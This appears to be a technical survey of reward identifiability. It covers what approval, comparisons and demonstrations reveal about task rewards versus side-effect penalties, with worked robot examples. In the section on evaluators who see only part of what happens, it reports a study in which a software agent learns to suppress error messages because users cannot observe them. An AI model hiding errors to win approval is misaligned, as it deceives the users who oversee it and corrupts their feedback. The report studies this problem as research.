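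Approval is a yes-or-no answer to whether a step is better than nothing, so its threshold is zero. If the evaluator makes mistakes of the kind just described, repeated answers determine the exact value of T + S for that step, whereas answers from an evaluator who never makes a mistake determine only its sign.

Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the form of the evaluator's mistakes. If an evaluator picks the worse option 10% of the time regardless of the gap in reward, the better option wins 90% of the time in every comparison, and the learner finds out only which option is better. The learner also needs to know β to use the formula. Otherwise, the data determine only βR, and the learner can't distinguish a careful evaluator with weak preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

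When the evaluator makes no mistakes, how much comparisons reveal about the rewards depends on the environment. Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 1.9, the robot can repeat either of them, and γ is 0.9. Taking the first action twice has a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the evaluator is indifferent between that and taking the second action once. This determines the ratio of the rewards but not their scale. If the robot instead does just one of three jobs and then stops, rewards of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same comparisons as rewards of 1, 2 and 300. Skalse and colleagues prove that noiseless comparisons of fragments never determine the scale, and at worst determine only the order of the step rewards and which of them are positive, negative or zero.

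Knowing the order of the jobs is not enough when actions have uncertain results. Suppose the second job is worth 2, and the third fails half the time, with failure worth nothing. If success at the third job is worth 3, its average value is 1.5, so the robot should choose the second job. If success is worth 300, the average is 150, so the robot should choose the third. The comparisons are identical in both cases. The evaluator can reveal the difference by comparing gambles, such as an even chance of the third job or nothing against the second job for certain. Unlimited comparisons of gambles between whole runs would determine everything about the summed reward except its scale, the shaping and the rewards for impossible steps.

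Skalse and colleagues have only a partial result for noiseless comparisons of whole runs without gambles. Those comparisons leave at least the same three things undetermined, and more in some environments.

### Demonstrations

Demonstrations from an expert who always acts optimally show which actions are best but not how much better they are. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.9, and the expert takes a six-step detour rather than a three-step route past a fragile vase. The detour loses an extra 4.69 − 2.71 = 1.98 in discounted reward, so the expected penalty for the short route must exceed 1.98, but it could be 2 or 2,000. According to Skalse and colleagues, the rewards that fit such an expert are those that make the same actions optimal in every state. This result assumes that the expert takes every optimal action some of the time. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere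 would fit any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal.

An expert who makes mistakes is more informative, for the same reason as an evaluator who does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an expert who is rewarded for some randomness as well as for doing well, and who therefore takes each action with a probability that grows with its value. They prove that the rewards which fit this expert are exactly those of the form

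R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, λ measures how much the expert values randomness, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. The function v stands for the expected future value of each state. It can be any function, because the expert's choices do not reveal that value.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. A room with 25 states and 4 actions has 100 rewards to find. The four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so only three are independent, which gives 75 equations. That leaves 25 free numbers, one for each state, and they act as a potential.

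Cao and colleagues also show that observing the expert under two different discount factors recovers the reward up to a constant. For example, with a discount factor of 0.5, the first vase owner's one-off charge is still 9, but the second owner's charges of 1 per later step total only 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, so the second owner would take far more risks with the vase than the first. Demonstrations in sufficiently different environments also recover the reward up to a constant.

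The reward may also depend on the state that results from an action, which made no difference in the first section but creates a further ambiguity here. Suppose that squeezing past the vase knocks it over half the time and earns an average reward of −1. The expert's choices depend only on this average. An average of −1 could come from a reward of 0 when the vase stays up and −2 when it falls, or from −2 when it stays up and 0 when it falls. If the owner then moves the vase to a carpet where it falls only one time in ten, the first reward averages −0.2 and the second averages −1.8.

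Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward fitted to data from the old environment can have any average value in the new one wherever the probabilities of outcomes differ between the two. This problem disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action. The penalty for a fallen vase then has to come on the next step, when the fall is already part of the state.

### Whether the sum is enough

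All these results set limits on what the learner can know about T + S. At best, the learner knows the sum for every possible step, either from noisy comparisons of fragments or from exact scores for single steps. Skalse and colleagues note that combining two sources of feedback can remove ambiguity if each separates rewards that the other cannot. But combining them does not help to split the sum into T and S if both sources depend only on the sum.

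The tolerance test can show when this matters. Skalse and colleagues apply it to one reward, and its application to a pair is original to this report. Suppose the learner knows T + S exactly but has adopted the pair (T + h, S − h) instead of the true pair (T, S). The effect on four uses is as follows.

- For the same task with the same weighting, the robot maximises (T + h) + (S − h) = T + S, so h has no effect.
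- If the owner now wants the penalty to count w times as much, the robot maximises T + wS + (1 − w)h. The error grows with the change in weighting.
- For a new task with a known reward T₂, the robot maximises T₂ + S − h, so the whole of h enters as an error.
- If the task takes priority and the penalty only breaks ties, the robot first maximises T + h, which again contains the whole error.

Suppose a robot can carry a box by the window, past the plants, or through the hall. The owner's exact scores are 4 for the window route and 3 for the hall route. The table shows three explanations of these scores. Its last column concerns a new errand, which has a task reward of 1 by the window and 0 through the hall.

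| Explanation | Window (T, S) | Hall (T, S) | Same job | Task first | New errand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | (4, 0) | (3, 0) | Window | Window | Window |
| Damage by the window | (6, −2) | (3, 0) | Window | Window | Hall |
| Damage in the hall | (4, 0) | (5, −2) | Window | Hall | Window |

All three explanations give the same result for the job the owner scored but different results for the other two uses, even though the learner has exact scores and S is never positive.

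If h is a potential-shaping term, it is harmless even for a new task, because T₂ + S − h has the same best policies as T₂ + S, provided the runs are endless and the discount factor stays the same. A robot that learns to protect the vase therefore doesn't need to know whether its owner penalizes a breakage once or a little on every later step. For such tasks, knowing S up to shaping is enough to carry the penalty over, so any assumption that separates T from S only has to rule out the other choices of h.

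### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

So far the evaluator has seen everything that affects the score. But an owner who is out while a robot works may judge it by how the room looks afterwards. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an evaluator who sees only some observations, forms a belief about which runs could have led to them, and compares the expected returns under that belief. The evaluator makes the same kind of mistakes as one who sees everything.

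Lang and colleagues then ask what a learner could recover if it knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly and had unlimited comparisons. Two return functions fit the data equally well if their difference, apart from a constant, averages to zero under the evaluator's belief whatever the evaluator observes, and can be produced by adding up rewards for the states along each run.

Suppose two outcomes look alike and the evaluator thinks them equally likely. Returns of 1 and −1 average 0, as do returns of 0 and 0. If some reward can produce the first pair of returns, the evaluator makes the same choices under it as under a reward that produces the second pair. This example is original to this report, but it follows from the theorem. If the evaluator trusts the robot enough to be 90% confident in the first outcome, a gain of 1 there offsets a loss of 9 in the second, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0.

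For task rewards and side-effect penalties, this is worse than the shift by h. Suppose the robot delivers a box to a room where the owner can't see whether anything broke, and the owner thinks the probability of breakage is one half. If a delivery is worth T and a breakage S, the owner's score is T + S/2. Raising T by 1 and lowering S by 2 leaves the score unchanged but lowers the true sum for a delivery with breakage by 1, so the learner can't determine even T + S. Giving the two parts separate features doesn't help, because this change affects only the values of a delivery and a breakage. A delivery that the owner can watch from start to finish would help. If nothing breaks, its score is T, and the learner can then work out S from the earlier score.

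Lang and colleagues contrast this ambiguity with potential shaping, which does not change the best policy. In one of their examples, a software agent has to install two packages and can suppress error messages. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the user's comparisons reveal only an average of the rewards for the two cases. A reward that puts a very high value on succeeding with errors suppressed fits the data, and an agent trained on it would hide errors. In their other example, where the agent can print a long log, the comparisons determine the returns up to a constant because no sum of state rewards meets both conditions.

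Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated user, in two settings each. A learner that assumed the user saw everything never found the best policy, while one that took the user's beliefs into account found it in three of the four settings. In the fourth, where the returns were ambiguous, it continued to hide errors. The returns were also ambiguous in one of the three settings where it succeeded, and they attribute that success to luck.

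A real learner would have to estimate the user's beliefs. When the returns are otherwise unambiguous, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. A harder problem is that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complicated environment, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them. A household robot, for example, could estimate how likely its owner thinks it is that something broke, without modelling the owner's beliefs about where every object in the room is.

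### Choosing among the rewards that remain

A robot may have to act while many rewards are still in the feasible set. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and proceed as if it were the true reward. The paper proposes a more cautious rule. For each option, find the largest loss it could cause under any reward in the feasible set, and then choose the option for which this largest loss is smallest:

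minimise over x the maximum over R of L(R, x).

L(R, x) is the loss from choosing x when R is the true reward. Each x has a maximum loss over the rewards consistent with the feedback, and the smallest of these maximums measures how uninformative the feedback is for choosing x.

Measuring the possible loss in reward makes the tolerance test a matter of degree. Suppose the feedback leaves two possible rewards, which assign the values (1, 0, 0) and (0.99, 1, 0) to three actions. The first action is best under one reward and the second is best under the other, so planning fails the test of Skalse and colleagues. But a robot that takes the first action loses at most 0.01, whichever reward is correct.

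The best reward to plan with can lie outside the feasible set. Suppose the two remaining rewards are (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). A robot that adopts either one takes the first or second action and loses 1 if the other reward is true. The third action loses only 0.5 either way, but neither reward makes it the best. To get the robot to take it, the designer has to supply a reward such as (0, 0, 1), which the feedback has ruled out. Adding every weighted average of the two rewards to the feasible set doesn't change this, because none of them makes the third action the only best one.

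In the paper's numerical example, a learner estimates how much a simulated person, Alice, prefers the first of two driving policies to the second. The true value is 0.39, and six pieces of feedback narrow the possible values to a range from −0.62 to 1.02. The cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. That is half the maximum error of an arbitrary choice from the feasible set, which could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the learner still can't tell which policy Alice prefers.

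Splitting a summed reward is harder for this method because the feasible set has no limits. In the two-route example, either penalty could be −2 or −2,000, so either route could lead to an arbitrarily large loss on the new errand. The designer first has to set a limit based on what they know about the house, because the approval data don't support one. If neither penalty can be worse than −2, the window route loses at most 1 and the hall route at most 3, so a robot that must commit to one route should take the window route.

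## Box-pushing and driving robots whose approval labels are read as side-effect labels

If the designer fixes the task reward T before the learner collects any feedback, the learner can't shift reward from S to T. Saisubramanian and colleagues first proposed this idea in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) and built their side-effect method on it. Their robot starts with a complete model of its task and no knowledge of side effects, and it uses feedback only to learn a penalty. This penalty is an estimate of S if the feedback concerns only side effects, but any complaints about the task end up in it too.

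### Putting the task first

The robot puts its task first and reduces side effects only if the loss in expected task reward stays within the slack, δ, which is the largest loss the user will accept. With a slack of zero, it could avoid side effects only when several policies tied for the highest expected task reward.

When the robot knows which actions are harmful, a short calculation gives the smallest slack that avoids all of them:

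1. Find the best expected task reward with every action available.
2. Disable every action that causes a side effect, and find the best expected task reward again.
3. Take the difference as the slack. If the robot can no longer finish the task, set the slack to infinity.

Suppose that pushing a box straight across a rug takes 10 moves, 3 of them on the rug, and pushing it around the rug takes 14. If each move lowers the reward by 1, the slack is 4, and a robot with that much slack will go around.

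The planner enforces the limit one step at a time. In each state, it keeps only the actions whose expected task reward is within (1 − γ)δ of the best. Losing that much at every step forever adds up to δ after discounting, so the total loss can't exceed the slack δ. As written, this rule is stricter than a limit on the total loss. With γ = 0.95, a single step may use only a twentieth of the slack, which rules out any detour that loses more than that at one fork. The examples below ignore discounting and apply the slack to the whole route.

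### How feedback becomes a penalty

People can rarely say exactly how bad a side effect is, so the learner uses a crude scale. It gives every acceptable action a penalty of 0 and every unacceptable action the same penalty, k. Saisubramanian and colleagues set k to the largest penalty in the problem, which is 10 in their experiments. (They write penalties as positive costs, so a penalty of 10 means S = −10.)

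For approval feedback, the robot picks states and actions at random and asks whether each action is acceptable. A strict evaluator rejects every action with a side effect, while a lenient one rejects only those with severe side effects. The learner then records these penalties:

| Feedback | No side effect | Mild side effect | Severe side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Strict approval | 0 | 10 | 10 |
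| Lenient approval | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Strict approval exaggerates mild side effects, which matters when the robot can't avoid all harm. Suppose one route has 3 severely harmful steps and another has 4 mildly harmful ones. The true penalties are 30 and 20, but a robot trained on strict approval estimates them as 30 and 40, so it chooses the first route, which is worse.

For corrections, the robot carries out the best policy for its task while a person watches. If the person interrupts and names a better action, the learner marks every other action in that state as unacceptable. If the person doesn't interrupt, it marks the robot's action as acceptable. In the driving problem, the car can move in four directions at two speeds, so after one correction the learner marks seven actions as unacceptable, including any harmless ones.

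For demonstrations, a person performs the whole task a few times. In each state the person visits, the learner compares the person's action with the one the robot would have taken. The robot's action gets a penalty of k if the two differ and 0 if they match. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this method "demo-action mismatch".

Finally, the learner fits a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the penalty in situations it hasn't seen. The robot then plans again with the predicted penalty as its second objective.

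### Results in simulation

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on box-pushing and driving, using five 15-by-15 grids for each, and averaged the results over 100 trials. In box-pushing, every action takes one unit of time. Pushing the box has a penalty of 10 on one type of surface, 5 on another and 0 elsewhere. In driving, a fast move has a cost of 1 and a slow move has a cost of 2. Driving fast through a puddle has a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is near enough to be splashed. An oracle, a source that knows the right answers, replaced the human.

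When the robot could avoid all side effects, corrections needed the fewest samples. Strict approval and exact penalties for randomly chosen actions both greatly reduced side effects after 500 queries. Lenient approval did less well because it gives no information about mild side effects. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more did not always minimize the penalty. They give few examples of unacceptable actions and no information about states the demonstrator never visits. Some demonstrated actions also exceeded the robot's slack.

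In other box-pushing grids, every path to the destination crossed a harmful surface. The slack calculation then gives infinity, so Saisubramanian and colleagues set the slack to 15% of the expected task cost, about the upper end of its usual range when side effects were avoidable. Strict approval did worse here because it can't distinguish mild harm from severe harm. Demonstrations did about as well as the other methods.

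They also varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated value. More slack tended to reduce side effects, and the cost of the task changed little.

In all of these tests, the oracle's disapproval depended only on side effects, so the results show how well the method works when its main assumption is true, but they don't test that assumption.

### When a "no" is about the task

The method assumes that every disapproval is about a side effect. Without this assumption, a rejected action may have a task fault, a side-effect fault or both, as with the either-fault rule. The examples from here through the discussion of known task rewards are original to this report.

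In the earlier example, the box takes 10 moves to push across the rug or 14 to push around it, and two moves in the detour take it away from its destination. If the owner rejects pushes on the rug because of the dirt, and any move away from the destination because it looks pointless, the learner records a penalty of 10 for both. A slack calculation that uses these labels disables both kinds of move, even though moving away from the destination harms nothing. No route remains, so the slack is infinite, as if the side effect were unavoidable. If the designer then sets the slack to 15% of the task cost, the robot can take only 1.5 extra moves. It therefore pushes the box across the rug, even if the owner would gladly have accepted four extra moves to keep the rug clean.

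The choice of features can filter out some of these complaints. In the box-pushing experiments, the model predicted the penalty from whether the robot is pushing the box and the type of surface. A model with only these features can't represent a penalty for moving in the wrong direction. It averages the labels for all pushes on bare floor, so objections to some of those pushes become a small penalty on all of them.

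If the owner rejects a fifth of the pushes on bare floor, each one gets a penalty of 2. The predicted penalty is then 3 × 10 + 7 × 2 = 44 for the route across the rug and 14 × 2 = 28 for the detour, so a robot with enough slack still takes the detour. But if the robot asks about moves in random directions, about half of them will take the box away from its destination, and the owner will reject those. Each push on bare floor then gets a penalty of 5, and the robot crosses the rug because that route totals 65 and the detour totals 70. In this room, the filter works as long as the owner rejects fewer than about 43% of the pushes on bare floor.

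However, averaging creates a problem for the slack calculation. If the calculation disables every action with a predicted penalty above zero, it will disable all pushes on bare floor. The designer would need to ignore predicted penalties below some threshold, such as 5.

Choosing which features the model uses can't filter out a complaint that depends on those features. If the owner thinks it is pointless for the robot to move without the box, the model can represent this complaint exactly, and it will penalise the robot for going to fetch the box. In the driving problem, the features are speed, puddles and pedestrians. Suppose a passenger rejects slow driving because it wastes time and rejects fast driving through puddles because of the splash. Both ways of passing a puddle then have a penalty of 10. Since the planner breaks ties in favour of the task, the car drives through fast and splashes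 people.

Removing features is not a general solution. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested box-pushing without the surface type and driving with speed as the only feature. In both cases, the robots were worse at avoiding side effects because the remaining features could not show where the harm occurred.

Demonstrations can also lead the learner to penalise harmless actions when the person and the robot want exactly the same thing. Suppose the destination is five squares up and five to the right on bare floor, so 252 shortest routes are equally good. The person goes up first, but the robot's policy is to go right first. The learner gives the robot's actions a penalty of 10 in the first five states on the person's route, where the two actions differ, and none in the last five, where they match. If surface and pushing are the only features, the average penalty for a push on bare floor is 5,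 the same as the true penalty for a mild side effect. The learner could avoid this error by penalising the robot's action only when the person's action was worse for the task, since the person must then have had some other reason to choose it.

### What a known task reward is worth

A known T can do more than set priorities, because the learner can use it to interpret the feedback. Suppose the evaluator reports the exact value of

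f = aT + S,

where T is known and a is an unknown positive weight for how much the evaluator cares about the task. If a were known, the learner could subtract aT and obtain S. But for any other weight a′,

aT + S = a′T + [S + (a − a′)T].

The learner can therefore replace S with S + (a − a′)T without changing any score. Knowing T reduces the ambiguity from an arbitrary function h to multiples of one known function. In a room with 100 combinations of state and action, this leaves 101 unknowns for 100 equations, compared with 200 unknowns when neither part is known.

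Features can remove the remaining ambiguity. If S is a weighted sum of the side-effect features in the matrix Ψ, the earlier rank condition becomes

rank[T Ψ] = rank Ψ + 1,

because T is the only task feature. The learner can find a and S exactly when no weighted sum of the side-effect features equals T on the observed steps.

Both domains above fail this test if S can be any function of the features the experiments used. In box-pushing, T is −1 for every move, and a constant is a function of any features. Raising a by 1 lowers every score by 1, which the learner can offset by raising S by 1 everywhere. In driving, T is −1 for fast moves and −2 for slow ones, so it is a function of speed. An anchor solves the problem in both cases. If a push on bare floor has no side-effect penalty, its score is −a. If driving on a dry road has no penalty at either speed, the scores are −a and −2a, so either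 score determines a and the other can be used to check it.

The test gives a different result if the evaluator judges each move by how much it delays the delivery. On an open floor, a move towards the destination causes no delay, while a move away adds two moves to the route because the robot has to come back. This delay depends on the direction of the move, which is not one of the side-effect features. Suppose a push towards the destination scores 0 on bare floor and −10 on the rug, while a push away from it on bare floor scores −3. Then a is 1.5 and the rug penalty is −10, if the penalty doesn't depend on direction.

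Yes-or-no answers can reveal the penalty relative to the value of time. If the owner approves of crossing the rug to save 5 moves but not to save 3, the owner considers the damage as bad as a delay of between 3 and 5 moves. More questions can narrow this range, and the robot needs only the ratio of damage to delay to plan for this owner.

A known T also suggests a simple improvement to the method of Saisubramanian and colleagues. If an owner rejects a move that is optimal for the task, the objection must be to a side effect, because the move causes no delay. If the owner rejects a wasteful move, the reason is ambiguous and the learner can discard the label. In the box-pushing room, the remaining labels would show that bare floor is harmless and that the rug is not. The improvement is less useful when the only harmless actions are wasteful, as when a car has to slow down for a puddle, because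 a rejection of slow driving would be ambiguous everywhere.

### Choosing which kind of feedback to request

Corrections teach the robot quickly but require constant supervision, while approval takes less effort but needs more queries. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, propose that the robot choose where to ask for feedback and in what format. It first groups states with similar features, then asks more questions in groups where recent answers disagreed with its predictions. It chooses the format f with the highest value of

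ψ(f) / [V(f) C(f)] + √(log t / (n(f) + ε)).

Here ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in format f, C(f) is the effort of answering in that format, t is the current round number, n(f) is how many times the person has used the format, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The second term makes the robot more likely to try formats it has rarely used. V(f) measures how much the model's predictions still differ from the labels after training. Anand and Saisubramanian call V(f) the information gain and say the robot maximises it, but the printed formula divides by V(f), which favours formats whose labels the model already predicts well.

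They tested the method in four simulated domains: a city where the robot can damage grass, a room with breakable vases, a box-pushing problem with hazard zones, and the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road. They simulated the answers in the first three and used recorded human play and eye movements for Freeway. They again used penalties of 0, 5 and 10, and averaged the results over 100 trials.

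The adaptive method matched or outperformed the alternatives at reducing side effects. In the city, its average cost of reaching the destination was 49.2, which is 36% higher than the 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects and slightly lower than the 51.4 for one that knew the true penalties. Anand and Saisubramanian nevertheless say that their method does not substantially affect task performance. Their planner, unlike the one in the earlier work, adds the two rewards with equal weights, so it has no slack to limit the increase in cost.

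The best order of feedback formats varied between domains. Asking for demonstrations before corrections gave a lower penalty with fewer queries in the box-pushing problem, but asking for corrections first worked better in the vase room. Approval worked considerably better combined with corrections than by itself.

Some feedback formats produce false labels even when every answer is accurate. For example, the robot can ask the simulated person which of two actions is safer. If both are safe, the person picks one at random, and the learner labels the other as severely harmful. If both are harmful, the learner labels one as acceptable.

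Annotated approval, one of the formats, can help separate T from S because it asks the person how severe a rejected action's side effect is. A person who rejects a slow but harmless move could answer "none" if the interface allowed it. But the simulated person could only choose between mild and severe, because the method assumes that every rejected action has a side effect.

The journal version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), adds a pilot study with 12 people and a study in which 30 people taught a robot arm. The arm had to carry a block to a bin without hitting cardboard boxes or a glass bowl. According to the abstract, the study showed that the method is practical and effective. The learner still treats an unexplained disapproval as a severe side effect.

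### What people's approval depends on

So far, the evaluator's signal has depended on the rewards of the steps being judged. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how far a fragment of behaviour falls short of the best possible decisions. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, it is

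regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)],

where V* is the best total reward obtainable from a state onwards. Suppose every move costs 1. Two moves towards the destination and two moves away from it both have a total reward of −2. But the regret is 0 for the moves towards the destination and 4 for the moves away, because the robot has wasted two moves and needs two more to return.

To test this idea, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a van makes deliveries. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road surface. People then compared pairs of fragments from the game. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. On comparisons not used for training, the prediction error was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the model based on summed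 reward and 0.57 for the one based on regret. This supports the regret model, but its advantage is modest and comes from a single map. The data are also comparisons rather than approvals. Because the game counted both delays and collisions in dollars, the results don't show whether people think about them separately.

If approval follows regret, the owner can object to the wrong step. In an example original to this report, a robot can take a six-move detour or a three-move corridor whose last move crosses a rug. Each move has a reward of −1, crossing the rug adds −10, and the robot can't turn back in the corridor. The totals are −6 for the detour and −13 for the corridor, so entering the corridor has a regret of 7. After that the robot has no alternative, so crossing the rug has a regret of 0. The owner therefore objects when the robot turns into the corridor, which happens on bare floor,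 but not when it pushes across the rug. A learner that uses the surface as a feature will penalise bare floor.

Knowing T doesn't fully correct this, because the regret for a sum of rewards is not the sum of the regrets. For the task alone, the detour has a regret of 3 and the corridor has none. Subtracting these regrets from the owner's reactions gives a side-effect penalty of 7 for the corridor and a bonus of 3 for the detour, which are both wrong even though the difference of 10 between them is correct.

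*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that assumes comparisons follow summed reward when they actually follow regret. The learner then recovers the optimal advantage, which is the negative of the regret for each step. If the learner recovers it without error, using it as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. That is enough for the original task, but a penalty learned this way depends on the routes available in the original room, and those routes may not exist in the next room.

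People's approval also depends on what the robot usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The instructions combined a task with something to avoid, and people rated each step from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, the dog crossed the green squares, took a slow route around them, or took the shortest route around them. In the third round, every dog took the slow route.

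| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the first step in round three | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Slow route around them | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Shortest route around them | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was the same in all three cases and didn't touch a green square. People tended to approve of it if the dog had previously crossed the green squares and to disapprove otherwise. A learner that treated every disapproval as a side-effect label would have penalised a harmless step. These people had been told to care about speed, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have responded if asked to judge only the damage.

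MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage of an action over the current policy π:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

Here V^π(s) is the expected return from following π, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and then following π. The results only partly fit this account. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, but people gave the repeated slow route a mean rating of −18.3. They may have been judging the dog against a better standard than its usual behaviour.

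Unlike regret, this advantage is additive for a fixed policy. The advantage for T + S is the advantage for T plus the advantage for S, so a learner that knows T and the policy can subtract the task part. If neither T nor S is known, changes in the policy don't help separate them, because every rating still depends only on T + S.

MacGlashan and colleagues also developed COACH, an algorithm that uses such feedback to adjust the policy directly. One of the researchers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a later version converges when the feedback equals the advantage. These methods learn a policy and not a reward, so they provide no separate penalty to use in a new task.

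Instructions probably affect what people object to. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), 60 people corrected a robot arm that was placing shapes into holes. The experimenters told them to guide the robot towards completing the task and promised more pay for more successes. Corrections given under these conditions are likely to concern the task, but the correction rule of Saisubramanian and colleagues would turn them into side-effect penalties.

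The opposite error is also possible, since people may approve of an action despite a safety concern. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared feedback that people volunteered while working with a robot to feedback that the system requested. People volunteered less feedback, but it revealed more safety concerns. The paper suggests that prompted people may respond to what has just happened and overlook an earlier moment when the robot came too close. It also suggests that the wording of the question may not have encouraged complaints about distance. A learner that records zero penalty for every approval would miss these concerns.

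No study appears to have tested directly whether people can separate task complaints from side-effect complaints when they give a single verdict. An experiment could show two groups the same mix of fast and slow, clean and damaging actions, and ask one group to judge only the damage and the other to judge everything. If the first group still rejected slow, clean actions more often than fast, clean ones, its disapprovals would not be pure side-effect labels.

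## An expert who obeys a safety limit

An expert's demonstrations, unlike an approval signal, don't include a judgement of the behaviour, so the learner has to infer what the expert wanted from what the expert did. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an expert who maximises a task reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit. For example, a removal firm might let a mover carrying boxes take a short cut across the rug on at most three trips in four. The learner is given this rule and has to infer how much the mover values the short cut.

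In the box-pushing experiments, the designer knew T and the robot learned S. Here the learner knows which actions are harmful, how much each one adds to the safety cost, and what the limit is, but it doesn't know T.

Let μ(s, a) be the share of time, with later steps counting for less, that the expert spends taking action a in state s. The expert chooses a policy to maximise

Σ μ(s, a) T(s, a) − f(μ), subject to Σ μ(s, a) Ψ(s, a) ≤ b,

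where Ψ is the safety cost and b is the limit. The term f is called a regularisation. In the main case it rewards the expert for some randomness, as in the work of Cao and colleagues. If f is strictly convex, a blend of two different behaviours always has a lower f than the average of their two values, which guarantees that exactly one behaviour is best.

### A limit that acts like a penalty

Suppose the firm dropped the limit and charged the mover a price ξ for each unit of safety cost. If crossing the rug were free, the mover might do it too often. As the price rose, the mover would cross less, and at some price ξ* the mover would do exactly what was best under the limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that such a price exists if f is strictly convex and some policy satisfies the limit with room to spare. The expert then behaves exactly like an unconstrained expert whose reward is

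T − ξ*Ψ.

The multiplier ξ* is zero if the limit does not change the expert's behaviour. Otherwise, the limit has the same effect as a side-effect penalty S = −ξ*Ψ, so the expert's behaviour, like an approval signal, depends on the sum of a task reward and a side-effect reward.

Without regularisation, a penalty can't fully replace the limit. Suppose crossing the rug is worth 1, going around is worth 0, and the mover may cross at most three quarters of the time. The best policy under the limit is to cross exactly three quarters of the time. The matching penalty is 1 per crossing, which makes both routes worth 0. A mover who faces this penalty instead of the limit is indifferent between the routes and could cross every time.

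### A choice between two actions

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's smallest example has one state and two actions, which correspond here to going around the rug and crossing it. The task reward is 0 for going around and 2 for crossing. Crossing also has a safety cost of 1, and the expert may cross at most 3/4 of the time. The regularisation is the usual reward for randomness, with a weight of 1.

Without the limit, the expert would cross with probability e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.88. The limit rules this out, so the expert crosses exactly 3/4 of the time. A learner that ignores the limit infers the gap between the two rewards from the odds:

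ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The true gap is 2, and the missing 0.90 is the weight ξ* on the limit. A learner that takes the limit into account knows only that

(reward gap) − ξ = ln 3, with ξ ≥ 0.

Every pair that satisfies this equation fits the demonstrations. The gap is therefore at least 1.10, with no upper bound. The table shows three of these pairs. Its last three columns, which are original to this report, show how often each expert would cross under a different limit.

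| Reward gap | Weight on the 75% limit | Limit of 50% | Limit of 80% | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 50% | 80% | 88% |
| 4 | 2.90 | 50% | 80% | 98% |

Tightening the limit never distinguishes these experts, because they all cross as often as it allows, but loosening it can. If the limit is 95% and the expert crosses only 88% of the time, the limit isn't affecting the choice, so the weight must be zero and the gap is ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. The expert's behavior under a limit that doesn't bind is therefore an anchor, because the penalty is known to be zero.

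The weight also changes with the limit, even if the expert's tastes stay the same. With a reward gap of 2, the weight is 2 under a limit of 50%, 0.90 under a limit of 75%, and zero under a limit of 90%. A rug owner's dislike of dirt could plausibly stay the same from one job to the next, but the weight on a limit depends on how much the expert would gain by breaking it.

### What an active limit adds to the feasible set

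A limit is active when the expert uses all of it. For an expert who is rewarded for randomness, Cao and colleagues found that the feasible rewards consist of a term for the expert's action probabilities plus potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that each active limit adds another term. With one active limit, the feasible task rewards are those of the form

T(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] + ξΨ(s, a), with ξ ≥ 0.

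The symbols λ, π and v have the same meanings as before. The new term, ξΨ, raises the reward for harmful actions in proportion to their safety cost. The learner can raise these rewards by any amount, because the limit would still stop the expert from taking the actions more often. Lowering the rewards below the values that ordinary inference gives would make the expert take the actions less often than the demonstrations show.

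In the first section, any function h could be moved between T and S. Knowing the safety cost restricts h to multiples of Ψ, apart from shaping. Without a safety limit, the learner had 25 free numbers in the room with 25 states and 4 actions. An active limit usually adds one more.

A safety cost that is itself a shaping term adds nothing. Suppose the cost charges for knocking over a plant and refunds the charge in the way described earlier. Every policy then has the same total cost from a given starting state, so a limit on that cost can't influence the expert. (This observation is original to this report.)

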